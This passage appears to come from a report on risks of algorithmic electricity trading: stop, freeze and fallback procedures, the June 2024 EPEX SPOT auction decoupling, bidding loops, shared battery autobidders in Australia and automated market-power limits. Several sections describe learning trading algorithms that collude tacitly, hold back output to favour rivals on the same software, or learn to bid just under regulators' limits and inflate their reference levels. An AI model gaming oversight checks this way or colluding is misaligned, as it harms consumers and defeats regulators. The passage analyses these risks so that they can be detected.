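The trader can stop everything, as described above. She can also freeze trading, which cancels open orders and prevents new ones while the battery delivers the electricity already sold. Or she can switch to a fallback schedule, a short written rule for delivering the sold electricity and then selling the rest. For example, the rule might be to sell the remaining 100 MWh between 20:00 and 21:00 if the price is at least €100.

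| | Full stop | Freeze | Fallback schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Idle | Delivers the 100 MWh already sold | Delivers the 100 MWh, then sells 100 MWh at €130 |
| Result by 21:00 | Loss of €28,000, 200 MWh left | Income of €12,000, 100 MWh left | Income of €25,000, battery empty |
| When to use it | Physical danger, or nobody can control the battery reliably | The trading software is suspect but the battery works | The software will be unavailable for hours |
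| Main weakness | Leaves sales undelivered | Can't respond if the battery develops a fault | Ignores news that the rule doesn't cover |

A freeze is usually the best first response to a trading fault. It costs little if the alarm is false, and it gives the trader time to find out what happened. But if the battery is overheating, she should stop it at once and accept the €28,000 cost.

A freeze works only if the battery can deliver without the trading software. If one product handles both trading and dispatch, stopping the trading also stops the dispatch. The optimiser can avoid this by storing the confirmed delivery schedule for the next few hours in the battery's local controller. The controller then keeps following that schedule if the connection fails, and the separate safety protection can still disconnect the battery.

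The fallback rule also needs reliable data on the position, the stored energy and the current price, but it can do without the 40 inputs that may have caused the fault. In a market with central dispatch, the optimiser should also check what happens when its autobidder stops sending bids, since the last bid may stay in force until somebody replaces it.

### Taking over and restarting

Anyone on shift should be allowed to freeze trading without asking permission, because the minutes spent finding a manager may cost more than an unnecessary freeze. A full stop can be expensive, so when there is no physical danger it makes sense to reserve it for the shift leader. Restarting should be harder than stopping and should require an authorised person, as with the limit on repeated trades.

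The person who takes over needs a short handover that she can read in a minute or two:

- the position for each delivery period, taken from the exchange's records
- the stored energy and available power, taken from the battery
- any orders still open, and whether the algorithm can send more
- the suspected fault, and which data it may have affected
- who already knows, including the owner, the software provider, the balance-responsible party and the system operator.

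FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed, and its operators had heard about strange events on the lines, but neither group had all the information. On a trading desk, the developer may know that a forecast feed is down while the trader knows that the battery's sales look odd, so the procedure should bring both into the same call.

One trader can't immediately do by hand everything the software did. If she needs five minutes to check the position and stored energy of each battery, checking all 20 will take 100 minutes. The freeze therefore has to run safely for at least 100 minutes without her, or the optimiser needs a second person on call. If the same company is responsible for the imbalances of several batteries, she can also trade their combined surplus or shortage, which can replace up to 20 trades with one.

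Drills show how long a takeover actually takes and keep traders in practice. RTS 6 requires financial firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year and to test their emergency contacts periodically, including those for outside trading hours. An optimiser could hold an unannounced drill at night, with the provider's website unavailable, and measure the time from the fault to the alarm, to the stop and to a confirmed position.

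The optimiser should use the stopping time measured in the drill to review its limits. If the software can lose €500 a minute and a supervisor needs 20 minutes to stop it instead of the assumed six, the possible loss rises from €3,000 to €10,000. The optimiser then has to improve the procedure or tighten the limits.

Before restarting, somebody should confirm that:

- the optimiser has found the cause, or has isolated the part that contains it
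- its records match the exchange's and the battery's
- the input data is recent and changing normally
- a replay of the faulty decision now gives a sensible result
- the trader, and not only the developer, can see that alarms and controls work.

The last condition would have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen alarms at 15:08. If the optimiser can't find the cause, it can go back to an earlier version with tight limits, provided that version doesn't depend on the same suspect data. A repaired version needs new tests, like any other material change. For the first hour after a restart, the system should use only part of the battery's power.

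### When many batteries stop together

Stopping one battery completely is mainly a financial problem. But if a fault in a provider's platform stops dozens of batteries at the same moment, it may affect the grid.

Grid operators hold reserves that react automatically to a sudden loss. They size these reserves for a reference incident, the largest sudden imbalance they plan to withstand. For Continental Europe, this is 3,000 MW in either direction, which reflects the worst expected combination of outages, according to a text published by the Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025). Thirty batteries discharging at 100 MW each supply that amount. If a fault made batteries of this size switch from discharging to charging at full power, 15 would be enough to cause a 3,000 MW imbalance, because each would change the balance by 200 MW. Charging 300,000 cars at 10 kW each also draws 3,000 MW.

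If the optimiser's 20 batteries were all as large as the fund's and all discharging, their combined output would equal two-thirds of the reference incident. The optimiser would probably never cause a blackout by itself, but the reserve serves the whole of Continental Europe, and a power station may fail at the same time.

ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* says that 3,000 MW has proven to be enough in the recent past. That is reassuring about the kinds of failure grids have already experienced, but it gives little evidence about a new kind, in which common software disconnects plants in several countries. Operators can usually treat failures at separate power stations as unrelated, but not failures of batteries that are all controlled by one platform.

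The danger of a shutdown also depends on more than the total megawatts involved. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that an expert panel attributed the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid output reductions and generator disconnections. The panel did not describe a trading failure, but its findings suggest that the speed and location of a shutdown matter, because voltage may already be hard to control in the region where the plants are.

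The provider can reduce the risk by keeping each battery on its last confirmed schedule when the connection is lost, instead of setting its output to zero. If the batteries have to stop, they can do so gradually. Spreading a 3,000 MW change over ten minutes means a change of 300 MW a minute, which gives slower reserves time to respond. The batteries should also restart at different times. The system operator needs to know how many megawatts depend on each platform, because a register of individual batteries under different owners won't show it.

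### The European auction failure of June 2024

Exchanges also have to stop, switch to a fallback and restart, usually against a deadline. On 25 June 2024, EPEX SPOT upgraded its auction system, and at 10:08 its customers lost access. Orders for the joint European day-ahead auction were due at noon.

The official report comes from SDAC (2024), the partnership of exchanges and system operators that runs the joint auction. EPEX SPOT switched off the upgrade, but connections stayed too slow to use. At 11:30, EPEX SPOT alerted the Spanish exchange OMIE, which was coordinating the auction. The exchanges postponed the closing time to 12:20, but this did not solve the problem. At 13:05, EPEX SPOT ran out of time and the other exchanges continued without its orders, which the industry calls a partial decoupling. EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) says the system was responding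 again from 13:38, about half an hour too late.

EPEX SPOT then held separate auctions for the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, Austria, and Poland. It published the results at 15:06, 24 minutes before companies in those countries had to submit their delivery schedules. The Nordic and Baltic countries held a joint auction and had results at 17:40. Companies could therefore schedule their deliveries, and SDAC reports no threat to grid security anywhere in Europe.

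In EPEX SPOT's separate auction, the German price rose far above normal, to as much as €2,325.83 per MWh, according to *Electricity market in the second quarter of 2024* (2024) on SMARD, the German regulator's data site. The exchanges that were still coupled had received all the cross-border capacity, so EPEX SPOT's buyers had to rely on local sellers. Prices also differed widely between the separate auctions. Molteni (2024), in *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue*, reported a German price €489.08 above the French one. In the coupled auction, however, prices in Austria and neighbouring countries resembled those of previous days, as slides from the Austrian grid operator APG show.

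Germany thus had two auction prices for the same hour. SMARD's website showed the one from the unaffected exchanges, so the price of €2,325.83 never appeared there. A trading firm checking its prices there would have seen nothing unusual. Monitoring has to use the price at which the firm's own orders clear.

Suppose a supplier's software had entered an order in EPEX SPOT's fallback auction to buy 120 MWh at any price. At €2,325.83 per MWh, the electricity would have cost about €279,000, compared with €14,400 at €120 per MWh. With a lower price limit, the order would have gone unfilled and the supplier would have had to buy intraday instead. A trader with access to one of the other exchanges could also have placed the order there, since their order books reopened from 13:10 to 13:25. She would have had those 15 minutes to learn about the decoupling, choose an exchange and enter the order.

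Communication was the weakest part of the fallback. The first warning to the market, at 12:40, left out Nord Pool's Nordic areas, and a correction followed about ten minutes later. JAO, the office that sells capacity on cables between decoupled areas, received a message naming the wrong cables and did not have the complete list until 13:16.

JAO's auctions of this capacity normally produce results between 13:05 and 13:10, so companies can adjust their electricity orders afterwards. This time, JAO published the first results at 13:27, two minutes after the order books closed. SDAC's report says in one place that results were available shortly after the reopening, but its timetable contradicts this.

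Companies obtained at least 425 MW of capacity from Norway to the Netherlands for every hour of the next day and used none of it. Possible reasons are that the results came late and that nobody knew the Norwegian price until 17:40.

SDAC concludes that the common system and the decoupling process worked as expected and that communication needs to improve. The organisations that ran the fallback wrote this assessment themselves, but the record supports it on deadlines and grid security. It is less convincing for the companies that had to trade, because a procedure that runs on time is of limited use to them if the information arrives too late to act on.

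Firms should expect to need such fallbacks again. The June 2024 failure was the sixth partial decoupling in more than 3,700 auctions since 2014, and SDAC reported a seventh for 24 July. Intraday auctions have failed too. SIDC, the equivalent partnership for intraday trading, reported an automatic partial decoupling for 1 February 2025, after OMIE couldn't produce its order book (SIDC, 2025), and another for 16 January 2026, because OMIE was missing data from the Spanish grid operator (SIDC, 2026).

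The exchanges and system operators have since published joint guidance on communication, fallback steps and deadlines. EXAA's *SDAC Fallback Manual* (2025) announced that it would apply from 30 September 2025. They are also assessing a different fallback, described in EXAA's *Research Around SDAC Fallback Concept* (2026). Continuous intraday trading would replace JAO's separate auctions and supply a reference price if every exchange in a price zone were decoupled. In Germany in June 2024, other exchanges remained coupled, so the new reference price would not have replaced EPEX SPOT's local auction, and the supplier would still have needed a price limit on its order.

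## Detecting harm that appears only across the whole market

A firm that tests its software, limits its orders and watches its positions can still contribute, through its trading, to harm it can't see. Its monitor compares the firm's records with those of the exchange and the battery, but doesn't show what other firms' software is doing at the same time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and nobody can deduce it from any single part. The paper's scenarios for electricity grids include herding by trading software and collusion without an agreement. These scenarios were constructed to identify risks, so they don't show how often herding or collusion happens.

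Traders are mostly optimistic about how algorithms affect the market. Of the 19 companies that answered ACM's survey question on this, 17 expected algorithms to increase liquidity, which makes it easier to buy and sell, and 13 expected better price formation. Seven expected larger price swings, and four expected algorithms to amplify price movements. But a trader who sees only one firm's orders cannot easily judge effects across the whole market.

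### When two algorithms keep outbidding each other

Two buyers' algorithms can keep outbidding each other, just as two sellers' algorithms can keep undercutting each other. ACM calls this a "robot battle". Suppose firms A and B both want to buy electricity for 20:00, and each uses a rule that keeps its bid €0.10 above the highest competing bid. A will pay up to €90 per MWh and B up to €86. A third buyer has a standing bid of €70.

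| Stage | A's bid | B's bid | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | €70.10 | €70.20 | Each firm's software bids just above the other's |
| After 160 changes | €85.90 | €86.00 | B has reached its maximum |
| Next | €86.10 | €70.10 | B can't win, so it bids just enough to stay second |
| Next | €70.20 | €70.10 | A no longer needs to pay €86.10 |
| Restart | €70.20 | €70.30 | B can win again |

If one of the firms changes its bid every tenth of a second, the price climbs by €16 in 16 seconds, drops back and starts climbing again. Wind, demand and the available power stations don't change. The loop ends when somebody sells to one of the two firms, or when one of them has a reason to stop.

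Each firm could pass an inspection because the rule makes commercial sense, no bid exceeds the firm's maximum, and each firm makes about 300 changes a minute, half the rate at which the battery's message limit would block them. But other software may use the best bid as an input and react to its rise as if it reflected new information. Some of ACM's interviewees said that manual traders have to wait until such loops subside.

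The pattern can also resemble layering or spoofing, in which a trader enters orders that give a false impression of demand and then withdraws them. An investigator who sees only A's orders would find dozens of rising bids followed by a sudden retreat, and would need B's orders to explain the pattern. The timestamps must also be accurate enough to show who moved first.

Some exchanges limit how many orders a participant can enter in a short time, and a trader who reaches the limit must wait at least a second. This slows the loop but doesn't end it. Either firm could end it alone, for example by programming its algorithm to stop following the same rival after 20 changes without a trade. The firm would have to test this against a simulated competitor that follows rivals in a similar way, because a back-test can't produce the loop.

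Larger feedback loops can arise without competition over the best price. In a short squeeze, a sudden price rise forces companies that sold electricity before acquiring it to buy it back, which raises the price further. Some interviewees thought that fast algorithms could intensify such movements. Others replied that supply and demand drive prices, and that a well-programmed algorithm keeps monitoring a volatile market when a tired trader might lose concentration. Both views can be right, because software that steadies prices on an ordinary day may stop trading during a shock.

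### Many algorithms reacting to one signal

Algorithms can move together without tracking each other's orders if they respond to the same figure. The system operators in the Netherlands and Belgium publish the grid's imbalance almost in real time. A company that deviates from its schedule in the direction that reduces the imbalance can earn the imbalance price, so a battery owner has good reason to discharge when the grid is short of power. This also reduces the amount of balancing energy the system operator has to buy.

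The trouble begins when too many companies help at once. Suppose the grid is short of 300 MW, and each firm's software responds to every new figure by changing its output by 5% of the published imbalance. The first response is 15 MW per firm. If the imbalance is x and n firms respond, the next imbalance is:

x − 0.05nx = x(1 − 0.05n)

With a positive number for a shortage and a negative one for a surplus, the grid would develop as follows:

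| Firms responding | First figure | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 MW | 150 MW | 75 MW | 38 MW |
| 20 | 300 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 300 MW | −150 MW | 75 MW | −38 MW |
| 50 | 300 MW | −450 MW | 675 MW | −1,013 MW |

Ten firms reduce the shortage, and 20 eliminate it exactly. Thirty overshoot, but the swings die out. With more than 40, each swing is larger than the last. Every firm's software is the same in each row, and a 15 MW response to a 300 MW shortage looks modest in any firm's own records. A back-test would also miss the danger, because its data comes from a time when there were fewer batteries.

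Real swings can't grow forever, because batteries reach their maximum power and the operator's reserves counteract the imbalance. The calculation therefore shows how overreaction can arise, but not how often it occurs in either country. An operator could measure how often it occurs by checking whether the imbalance changes sign unusually often just after each publication, and whether metered battery output moved at the same moment. A change in the publication delay would provide a natural experiment, since a swing caused by the signal should shift by the same amount of time.

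If overreaction is common, the operator can publish the figure less often or include an estimate of the response already under way. Publishing less often would also weaken the helpful reactions. Firms could add small random delays, but few are likely to do so voluntarily because a firm that waits may earn less than one that doesn't.

ACM cites research suggesting that trading algorithms react more alike when firms obtain similar ones from third parties. An error in shared data can then affect all of these algorithms. Two firms with entirely different trading models may still make similar trades because they buy the same wind forecast.

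When bidders react alike, consumers can pay more even if the average price stays the same. Suppose consumers use 50 MWh in a quiet hour and 100 MWh in a busy one. With varied forecasts, the prices are €90 and €110 per MWh, and consumers pay €15,500. With one common forecast, all bidders raise and lower their offers together, and the prices become €80 and €120. The average of the two prices is still €100, but consumers now pay €16,000, because the €10 increase applies to twice as much electricity as the €10 decrease.

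### Shared autobidders in Australia

The best evidence on shared trading software comes from Australia, where the market operator publishes every battery's bids. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) combined these bids with prices and output for every five-minute interval from April 2025 to February 2026. Removing six days of sustained extreme prices left about 4.1 million observations, covering 52 batteries over 328 days.

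The market data doesn't identify the software behind a bid, so Eschenbaum worked out which software each battery used by hand, from investor documents, owners' public statements and known combinations of hardware and software. He could link 42 of the batteries, totalling 6.64 GW, to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder served 14 of them (2.32 GW) and Fluence's Mosaic served ten (2.19 GW), so two products controlled about two-thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

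The largest provider's share varies considerably by region. Of the capacity whose provider is known, Fluence had 63% in New South Wales, while Tesla had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria. In South Australia, the largest share was only 29%, held by the in-house system of the energy company AGL.

Eschenbaum used a disclosure reform to study how shared software responds to new information. On 1 July 2025, the market operator began to publish how full each region's batteries had been in the last five-minute interval, and how full each battery had been on the previous trading day. Before that, traders had to infer this from output and prices. When the fleet is nearly empty, electricity may be scarce later in the evening, so traders should offer their batteries' energy at a higher price.

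Eschenbaum calculated how closely the bids of each pair of batteries moved together within a day. A correlation of 1 means that they moved in step, and 0 means no such relationship. These are the averages for batteries' offers to sell energy:

| Pair of batteries | Price level of offers, before and after the reform | Timing of bid changes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369, then 0.371 | 0.216, then 0.354 |
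| Same provider, different regions | 0.221, then 0.178 | 0.196, then 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271, then 0.226 | 0.044, then 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217, then 0.180 | 0.050, then 0.035 |

Batteries with different providers hardly ever changed their bids at the same time, even in the same region, while batteries with a common provider often did, and more so after the reform. The evidence on price levels is weaker than Eschenbaum's summary suggests. He reports that same-provider bids moved together more strongly after the reform, but their correlation within a region barely changed. It rose only relative to the other pairs, whose correlations fell.

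The reform also seems to have improved bidding. Eschenbaum tested a random sample of alternative bids for energy and found that owners had missed a gain of more than A$1 in 21.7% of intervals before the reform and 8.8% afterwards. A regulator that withdrew the information to make bids less alike might therefore also make batteries less useful.

None of this shows that the software softened competition. Two owners who use the same forecast should both raise their offers when it predicts an expensive evening, even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. To distinguish softened competition from the effect of a shared forecast, Eschenbaum had to find cases in which an owner gave up profit and a rival with the same provider benefited.

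### A test for profit left on the table

Suppose a battery has offered some of its energy slightly above the market price, so that energy goes unsold. If its software had lowered the offer, the battery would have sold more and its owner would have gained A$200, after allowing for the value of keeping the energy for later. The extra supply would also have lowered the market price, and rival owners whose batteries use the same software would have lost A$250.

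An owner who cares only about its own profit should want the A$200. If the software instead gives the rivals' profit a weight of λ, moving the offer is worth:

200 − 250λ

This is zero or less only if λ is at least 200/250, or 0.8. Forgoing the change is rational only if the bidder counts each dollar of its rivals' profit as at least 80 cents of its own. An independent competitor has a λ of 0, while a bidder that treats the rivals' batteries like its own has a λ of 1.

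A single case proves little, because the estimated value of the stored energy could be wrong by A$200. Eschenbaum therefore examined 49,481 possible bid changes between 16:00 and 22:00, when batteries have the most influence on prices. Each change moved 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant quantity. The analysis covered 12 batteries with Tesla's software and seven with Fluence's, because these were the only two providers whose software was used by competing owners in the same region.

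For every change, he cleared the market again with an open-source copy of the operator's dispatch software. The copy's prices had a median error of A$0.05 per MWh and were within A$20 of the actual price in more than 97% of intervals. Each run gave him a new price and a new profit for every battery in the region.

He then looked for the weight that best explained the bids. For each weight, the method squares the gains left unexplained, so that large ones count more, and adds up the squares. In the example, a weight of 0 leaves A$200 unexplained, which adds 40,000 to the total. A weight of 0.4 leaves A$100 and adds 10,000, while 0.8 leaves nothing.

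For both providers, the best weight was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when the provider controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity near the market price. Eschenbaum concludes that batteries gave up profitable sales when those sales would have hurt other owners who used the same provider. Other firms would have borne 83% of the losses that the batteries avoided causing within their provider's group. A regulator that looked only at ownership would have counted these firms as independent.

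He also checked whether any other group of batteries would have produced the same result, because a restrained bid keeps the price higher for every battery that is selling, whichever software it uses. He formed 500 placebo groups from batteries with different providers and owners that were also near the market price, and matched them to the real groups in number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the group with the shared provider. If the provider made no difference, the real group would rank first among all 501 only about 0.2% of the time.

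Two further checks support the method. Owners should give their own other batteries a weight of 1, and Eschenbaum's estimate was about 1. The effect was also strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are accurate, and absent in bids submitted more than an hour ahead. If the effect came only from judging old bids with hindsight, it should have been strongest in the early bids.

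### What the Australian result leaves open

The result is strong evidence that the provider matters but weaker evidence of why, because Eschenbaum never saw the software or its objective. The study is also a preprint covering only 19 batteries with two providers.

In Eschenbaum's plotted results, counting the rivals' profit removes at most about 30% of the squared gains that independent bidding can't explain, so a weight near 1 doesn't mean that rivals' profit explains nearly all the restraint. The rest must come from something else that kept the batteries from selling, or from sizeable errors in the estimated values of stored energy.

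One possible explanation is a hidden cost: an owner may hold back because frequent use wears out the battery or breaches a warranty. Eschenbaum calculated how large such a cost would have to be to explain the bids equally well. For Tesla, it was A$16 per MWh in one range of market share and A$59 in another, and in two other ranges no finite cost was enough. For Fluence, it was between A$8 and A$28. He concludes that the required cost exceeds a benchmark of A$11 in every range, although the A$8 figure doesn't. The benchmark is also questionable because it measures how much his estimates change when he alters the calculation, and the actual cost of wear could be higher.

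Shared software could also produce restraint without giving weight to rivals' profit. Suppose three batteries with the same provider usually add 20 MW at the same time, and the price then falls by A$3. Software that learns from one battery's history might attribute the whole A$3 to that battery, although its share is only A$1. It would then overestimate the battery's effect on the price and hold back too much output. The placebo groups can't rule this out, because this error would also be specific to batteries with a shared provider. Consumers would pay more in either case, but here the remedy would be to improve the software's price model rather than change its objective.

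The 30% threshold also needs caution. Eschenbaum argues that his sample below 30% is large enough to reveal an improvement in fit as big as the one found above 30%. But when a provider has a small share, a lower price costs its other clients less, so even if its software counted their profit, the effect would be smaller and harder to detect. The threshold may partly reflect where the effect becomes large enough for the test to detect. It is also a share of battery capacity near the market price, excluding gas and hydro plants. The range of 30% to 70% on this measure corresponds to about 20% to 60% of all installed battery capacity.

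The measured price effect is small. The owner's most profitable bid change would have lowered the regional price by a median of A$1.28 per MWh and a mean of A$2.70. Multiplied by demand, these reductions would have saved consumers an estimated A$5.5 million a year, of which A$3.1 million relates to Tesla and A$2.4 million to Fluence. The total for the 11-month sample was A$4.6 million. Scaling that to 12 months gives only about A$5.0 million, so the annual figure presumably includes another adjustment.

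For comparison, the 6.64 GW of batteries with known providers would earn about A$1 billion a year at the 2024 average of A$150,000 per MW. Eschenbaum considers his estimate conservative because full coordination would withhold more than one battery's energy at a time. But the estimate could be too high, because he held all other bids fixed. If one battery had sold more, others might have saved their energy for later, and the price would have fallen less.

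Tesla and Fluence are in the best position to resolve the uncertainty. They could show an auditor what their software maximises for each owner, whether one client's private data can influence another client's bids, and how the software estimates its effect on the price. Replaying a few hundred disputed intervals with the rival batteries removed from the software's inputs would be more informative than a general assurance that each client's bids are independent.

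### Can separate algorithms learn to compete less?

Competitors might not need a common provider to keep prices high together. In tacit collusion, firms do this without an agreement because each has learned that a price cut leads to retaliation. In an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing algorithms learned to do this by trial and error, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. The experiment used a general model of competing sellers that did not include a grid or an electricity auction.

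In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) studied the question on a simulated grid with seven locations and four generators. Each generator's software chooses how steeply its offers rise above its true cost. At a cost of €20 and a slope of 60, for example, it offers the first unit of output at about €20 and the last at about €80. After each round, the software receives the generator's output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other generators' offers.

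The researchers trained the software for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 scenarios, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of cost difference, and a grid with or without limits on its lines. Prices rose well above the competitive level mainly when the lines had limits. High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a generator behind a full line can charge more without help from its rivals.

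They therefore chose the three most suspicious scenarios and tested how the generators behaved. In one test, they forced a generator to pursue its highest immediate profit and watched whether the others lowered their offers to punish it and later raised them again. In another, they let all the generators take turns choosing their most profitable immediate response. If an early gain led to lower profits for all of them, the generators had a reason to avoid starting a price war.

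| Scenario (all with line limits) | Punishment of the price cutter | Early gain followed by lower profits | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Yes | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, by two of the three rivals | Yes | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | No | Market power from the grid |

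A third test gave mixed results. The researchers retrained the software with a short memory and little weight on future profit. The punishments disappeared, which they count as support for collusion, but in many cases the offers stayed about as high as before. Much of the high price therefore didn't depend on the threat of punishment. The disappearance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because software with no record of a price cut can't punish it.

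It is doubtful whether the result would hold in a real market. Demand, costs and the grid stayed the same throughout each scenario. At one round every five minutes, 100,000 rounds amount to 347 days of identical conditions. A real bidder would have to distinguish the effect of a rival's price cut from that of a change in the wind. No new competitor could enter the simulated market, and all four generators used the same learning method.

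Each generator's bidding program saw only its own history, but it also had help during training from a second program, which judged the bids and could use information from the whole market. Independent competitors wouldn't normally share that information. A provider that trains software for several of them might come closer to having it, so the simulation may be a better warning about competitors that share a provider than about those that don't. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

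Earlier electricity simulations used a different standard. One counted an outcome as collusive only if every participant earned more than in any Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own bid. This standard is precise, but researchers can calculate every such equilibrium only in a very simple market. The newer tests work in more complicated markets but give less definite answers. Eschenbaum also cites simulations by Abada and Lambin in which independent learning algorithms made battery decisions that looked collusive.

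### What a regulator needs to see

Each mechanism leaves different evidence, but a regulator that looks only for high prices will confuse the mechanisms with each other and with ordinary scarcity.

| Mechanism | Trace | Data needed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbidding loop | The price repeatedly climbs and drops with few trades | Every order change, with firm, algorithm and exact time | Have the firms change their rules |
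| Reaction to one signal | The imbalance reverses soon after publication | Metered output and publication times | Change the signal or its timing |
| Restraint through shared software | Owners forgo gains that would hurt clients of the same provider | Bids, owners, providers and a way to clear the market again | Audit the provider's software |
| Tacit collusion by separate software | Rivals cut prices after a deviation and later raise them again | Long bid histories and grid conditions | Change market rules or relieve congested lines |

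Regulators should start with a register of software providers. Eschenbaum could not identify the provider for ten of the 52 batteries he studied, and he couldn't see when an owner changed provider. A regulator could require disclosure of both. The algorithm codes that ACER is due to receive may not be enough, because if each firm has its own code, ACER couldn't see that five firms rent the same product. The register should record the provider, the software version and the main suppliers of forecasts. The system operator could also use it to prepare for many batteries stopping at once.

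With such a register, a regulator can measure concentration by provider. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent. If five owners have 20% each, the index by owner is 5 × 20², or 2,000. If three of them use one provider and two use another, the index by provider is 60² + 40², or 5,200. Eschenbaum's index by provider ranged from 2,010 in South Australia to 4,620 in New South Wales. In Queensland and Victoria, concentration by provider was more than twice concentration by owner.

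A high index doesn't prove harm, since owners may choose the popular product because it is the best. A share of about 30% makes more sense as a reason to look more closely than as a legal limit. One preprint about one country can't justify a ban, and a cap on market share might force owners to use worse software.

Surveillance of order data also produces false alarms. The 42 batteries with known providers form 861 pairs. If all were innocent, a test for suspiciously similar bids that wrongly flags 5% of innocent pairs would flag about 43 of them. Placebo groups help because they show how similar the bids of unrelated batteries are in the same conditions. The regulator could then apply the laborious test for forgone profits only to the few cases that stand out.

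Even that test is easier in Australia than on Europe's continuous intraday market. Australia uses an auction, which has one set of bids and one calculation that a regulator can repeat. In continuous trading, changing one order could alter every order that follows, so nobody can calculate what would have happened with the same confidence.

European competition authorities also have a role. ACM's study did not cover collusion, but ACM says it watches for collusion in its other role as a competition authority. An energy regulator with the order data and a competition authority with powers to inspect the provider may each have only part of the evidence.

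### Automatic limits on market power

Regulators often take years to investigate high bids, so six US system operators use software that can lower a bid before it sets the price. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice in New England and New York.

New England's software first checks whether a firm is pivotal, meaning that the market can't meet demand and reserves without it. The software subtracts the firm's capacity from total supply and divides the result by demand plus reserves. The firm is pivotal if this ratio is below 1. If supply is 20,000 MW, the firm owns 2,500 MW, and demand and reserves come to 18,000 MW, the ratio is 17,500/18,000, or 0.97, so the firm is pivotal.

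The software then compares a pivotal firm's bids with a reference level, an estimate of a competitive price usually based on the plant's costs or past bids. A bid may exceed the reference level by up to $100 per MWh or 300%, whichever is less, so a plant with a reference level of $30 has a limit of $120. If the plant bids $125, the software checks whether this raises the market price by more than $100 or 200%, whichever is less. If it does, the software cuts the bid to $30 rather than $120, so exceeding the limit carries a penalty.

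The limits had not changed since the early 2000s, and in 2019 New England's software lowered no bids under this procedure. That could mean that the threat of intervention kept bids down or that the limits were too generous to matter. Fusar Bassini and colleagues compared bids just before and just after a firm became pivotal. The firm's market power is almost the same on both sides of that point, so a sudden drop in its bids would be a response to the check. In New York, they used grid congestion in the same way.

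Across each market, bids dropped by about $1 to $2 per MWh, too little to distinguish from chance. But in New England, about a third of the bidders studied changed their bids significantly, with a median reduction of $4 to $5. The paper's abstract gives 30% to 40% for each market, but its detailed results for New York show only 13% to 23%. The median reduction in New York was about $9 to $10 in the main estimates, but at least a quarter of the bidders with a significant response raised their bids. The New York result is less reliable because the researchers didn't know where the plants were and had to use an average for congestion.

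They also simulated stricter limits for New England in 2019. If the permitted margin above the reference level had been halved, the software would have intervened in 15 hours of the year and saved buyers about $9.6 million. Checking all firms, not only pivotal ones, would have affected 32 hours and saved $31.4 million. They assumed that firms would have kept bidding as before, which is unlikely once the rules change.

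A firm that knows it is under scrutiny can adapt by bidding just below the limit, as earlier simulations found. It can also raise its own reference level by submitting higher bids in hours when nobody checks them, and experiments with human participants have shown that this works. A trading model could learn both strategies without instruction, because the limit affects its profit like any other feature of the market. A company should test for this before release, and a regulator can look for bids that cluster just under the limit.

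Such limits are hard to apply to batteries. The value of a battery's stored energy can double within an afternoon, so a reference level based on the past 90 days may be badly wrong. If that level is too low, the software could force the battery to sell at 18:00 and leave it empty at 20:00, when the grid needs the energy more.

The limits would also miss most of the harm that the Australian study and the simulation describe. A price effect of A$1.28 is far below New England's threshold. In the two simulated scenarios that fit tacit collusion, the generators had 157 MW of capacity for only 66 MW of demand, and the system could have met that demand without any one of them. A system-wide check for pivotal firms would therefore not have detected a problem, though a check on congested lines might have.

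A regulator with a provider register could at least run the pivotal test on groups of firms. Suppose three owners each have 1,000 MW in a market with 20,000 MW of supply and 18,000 MW of demand and reserves. Without any one of them, the ratio is 19,000/18,000, or 1.06, so the screening software would check none of their bids. If all three use the same autobidder, the ratio without that provider's clients is 17,000/18,000, or 0.94, so the group is pivotal. The regulator would still need evidence that the autobidder treats them as a group before lowering their bids, but it would know which hours to examine.

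## Keeping household and business customers in control

Shared trading software can also control equipment in homes and businesses. A household that lets a supplier time its car charging is in much the same position as the fund with its battery, except that the fund could negotiate its contract, while the household usually gets an app and standard terms.

### How a parked car becomes something to trade

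Suppose 600 of a supplier's customers plug in their cars at 18:00, each with a 7 kW charger. If all the cars start charging immediately, they will use 4.2 MWh in the next hour. The supplier has already bought this electricity. The wholesale price is €250 per MWh for 18:00 and €50 for 03:00, so the supplier's software delays the charging, sells the 4.2 MWh and buys the same amount for 03:00. This earns €840, or €1.40 per car. An aggregator can also sell the delay to the system operator as balancing capacity. Home batteries are more flexible because they can feed electricity back, while a heat pump can stay off only as long as the house stays warm.

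The software needs data on which cars are connected, how much charge they need and when their owners will leave. It forecasts how many will stay connected, trades slightly less than the total, and sends instructions to each car or charger. If the customer earns a reward for using less electricity, the software also needs a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used.

The customer therefore hands over data as well as control of the timing, and the data can reveal when somebody is at home. Several companies may handle the data. WardsAuto reports that US utilities work with software providers such as EnergyHub and WeaveGrid, which have partnerships with carmakers including General Motors, Ford and Rivian.

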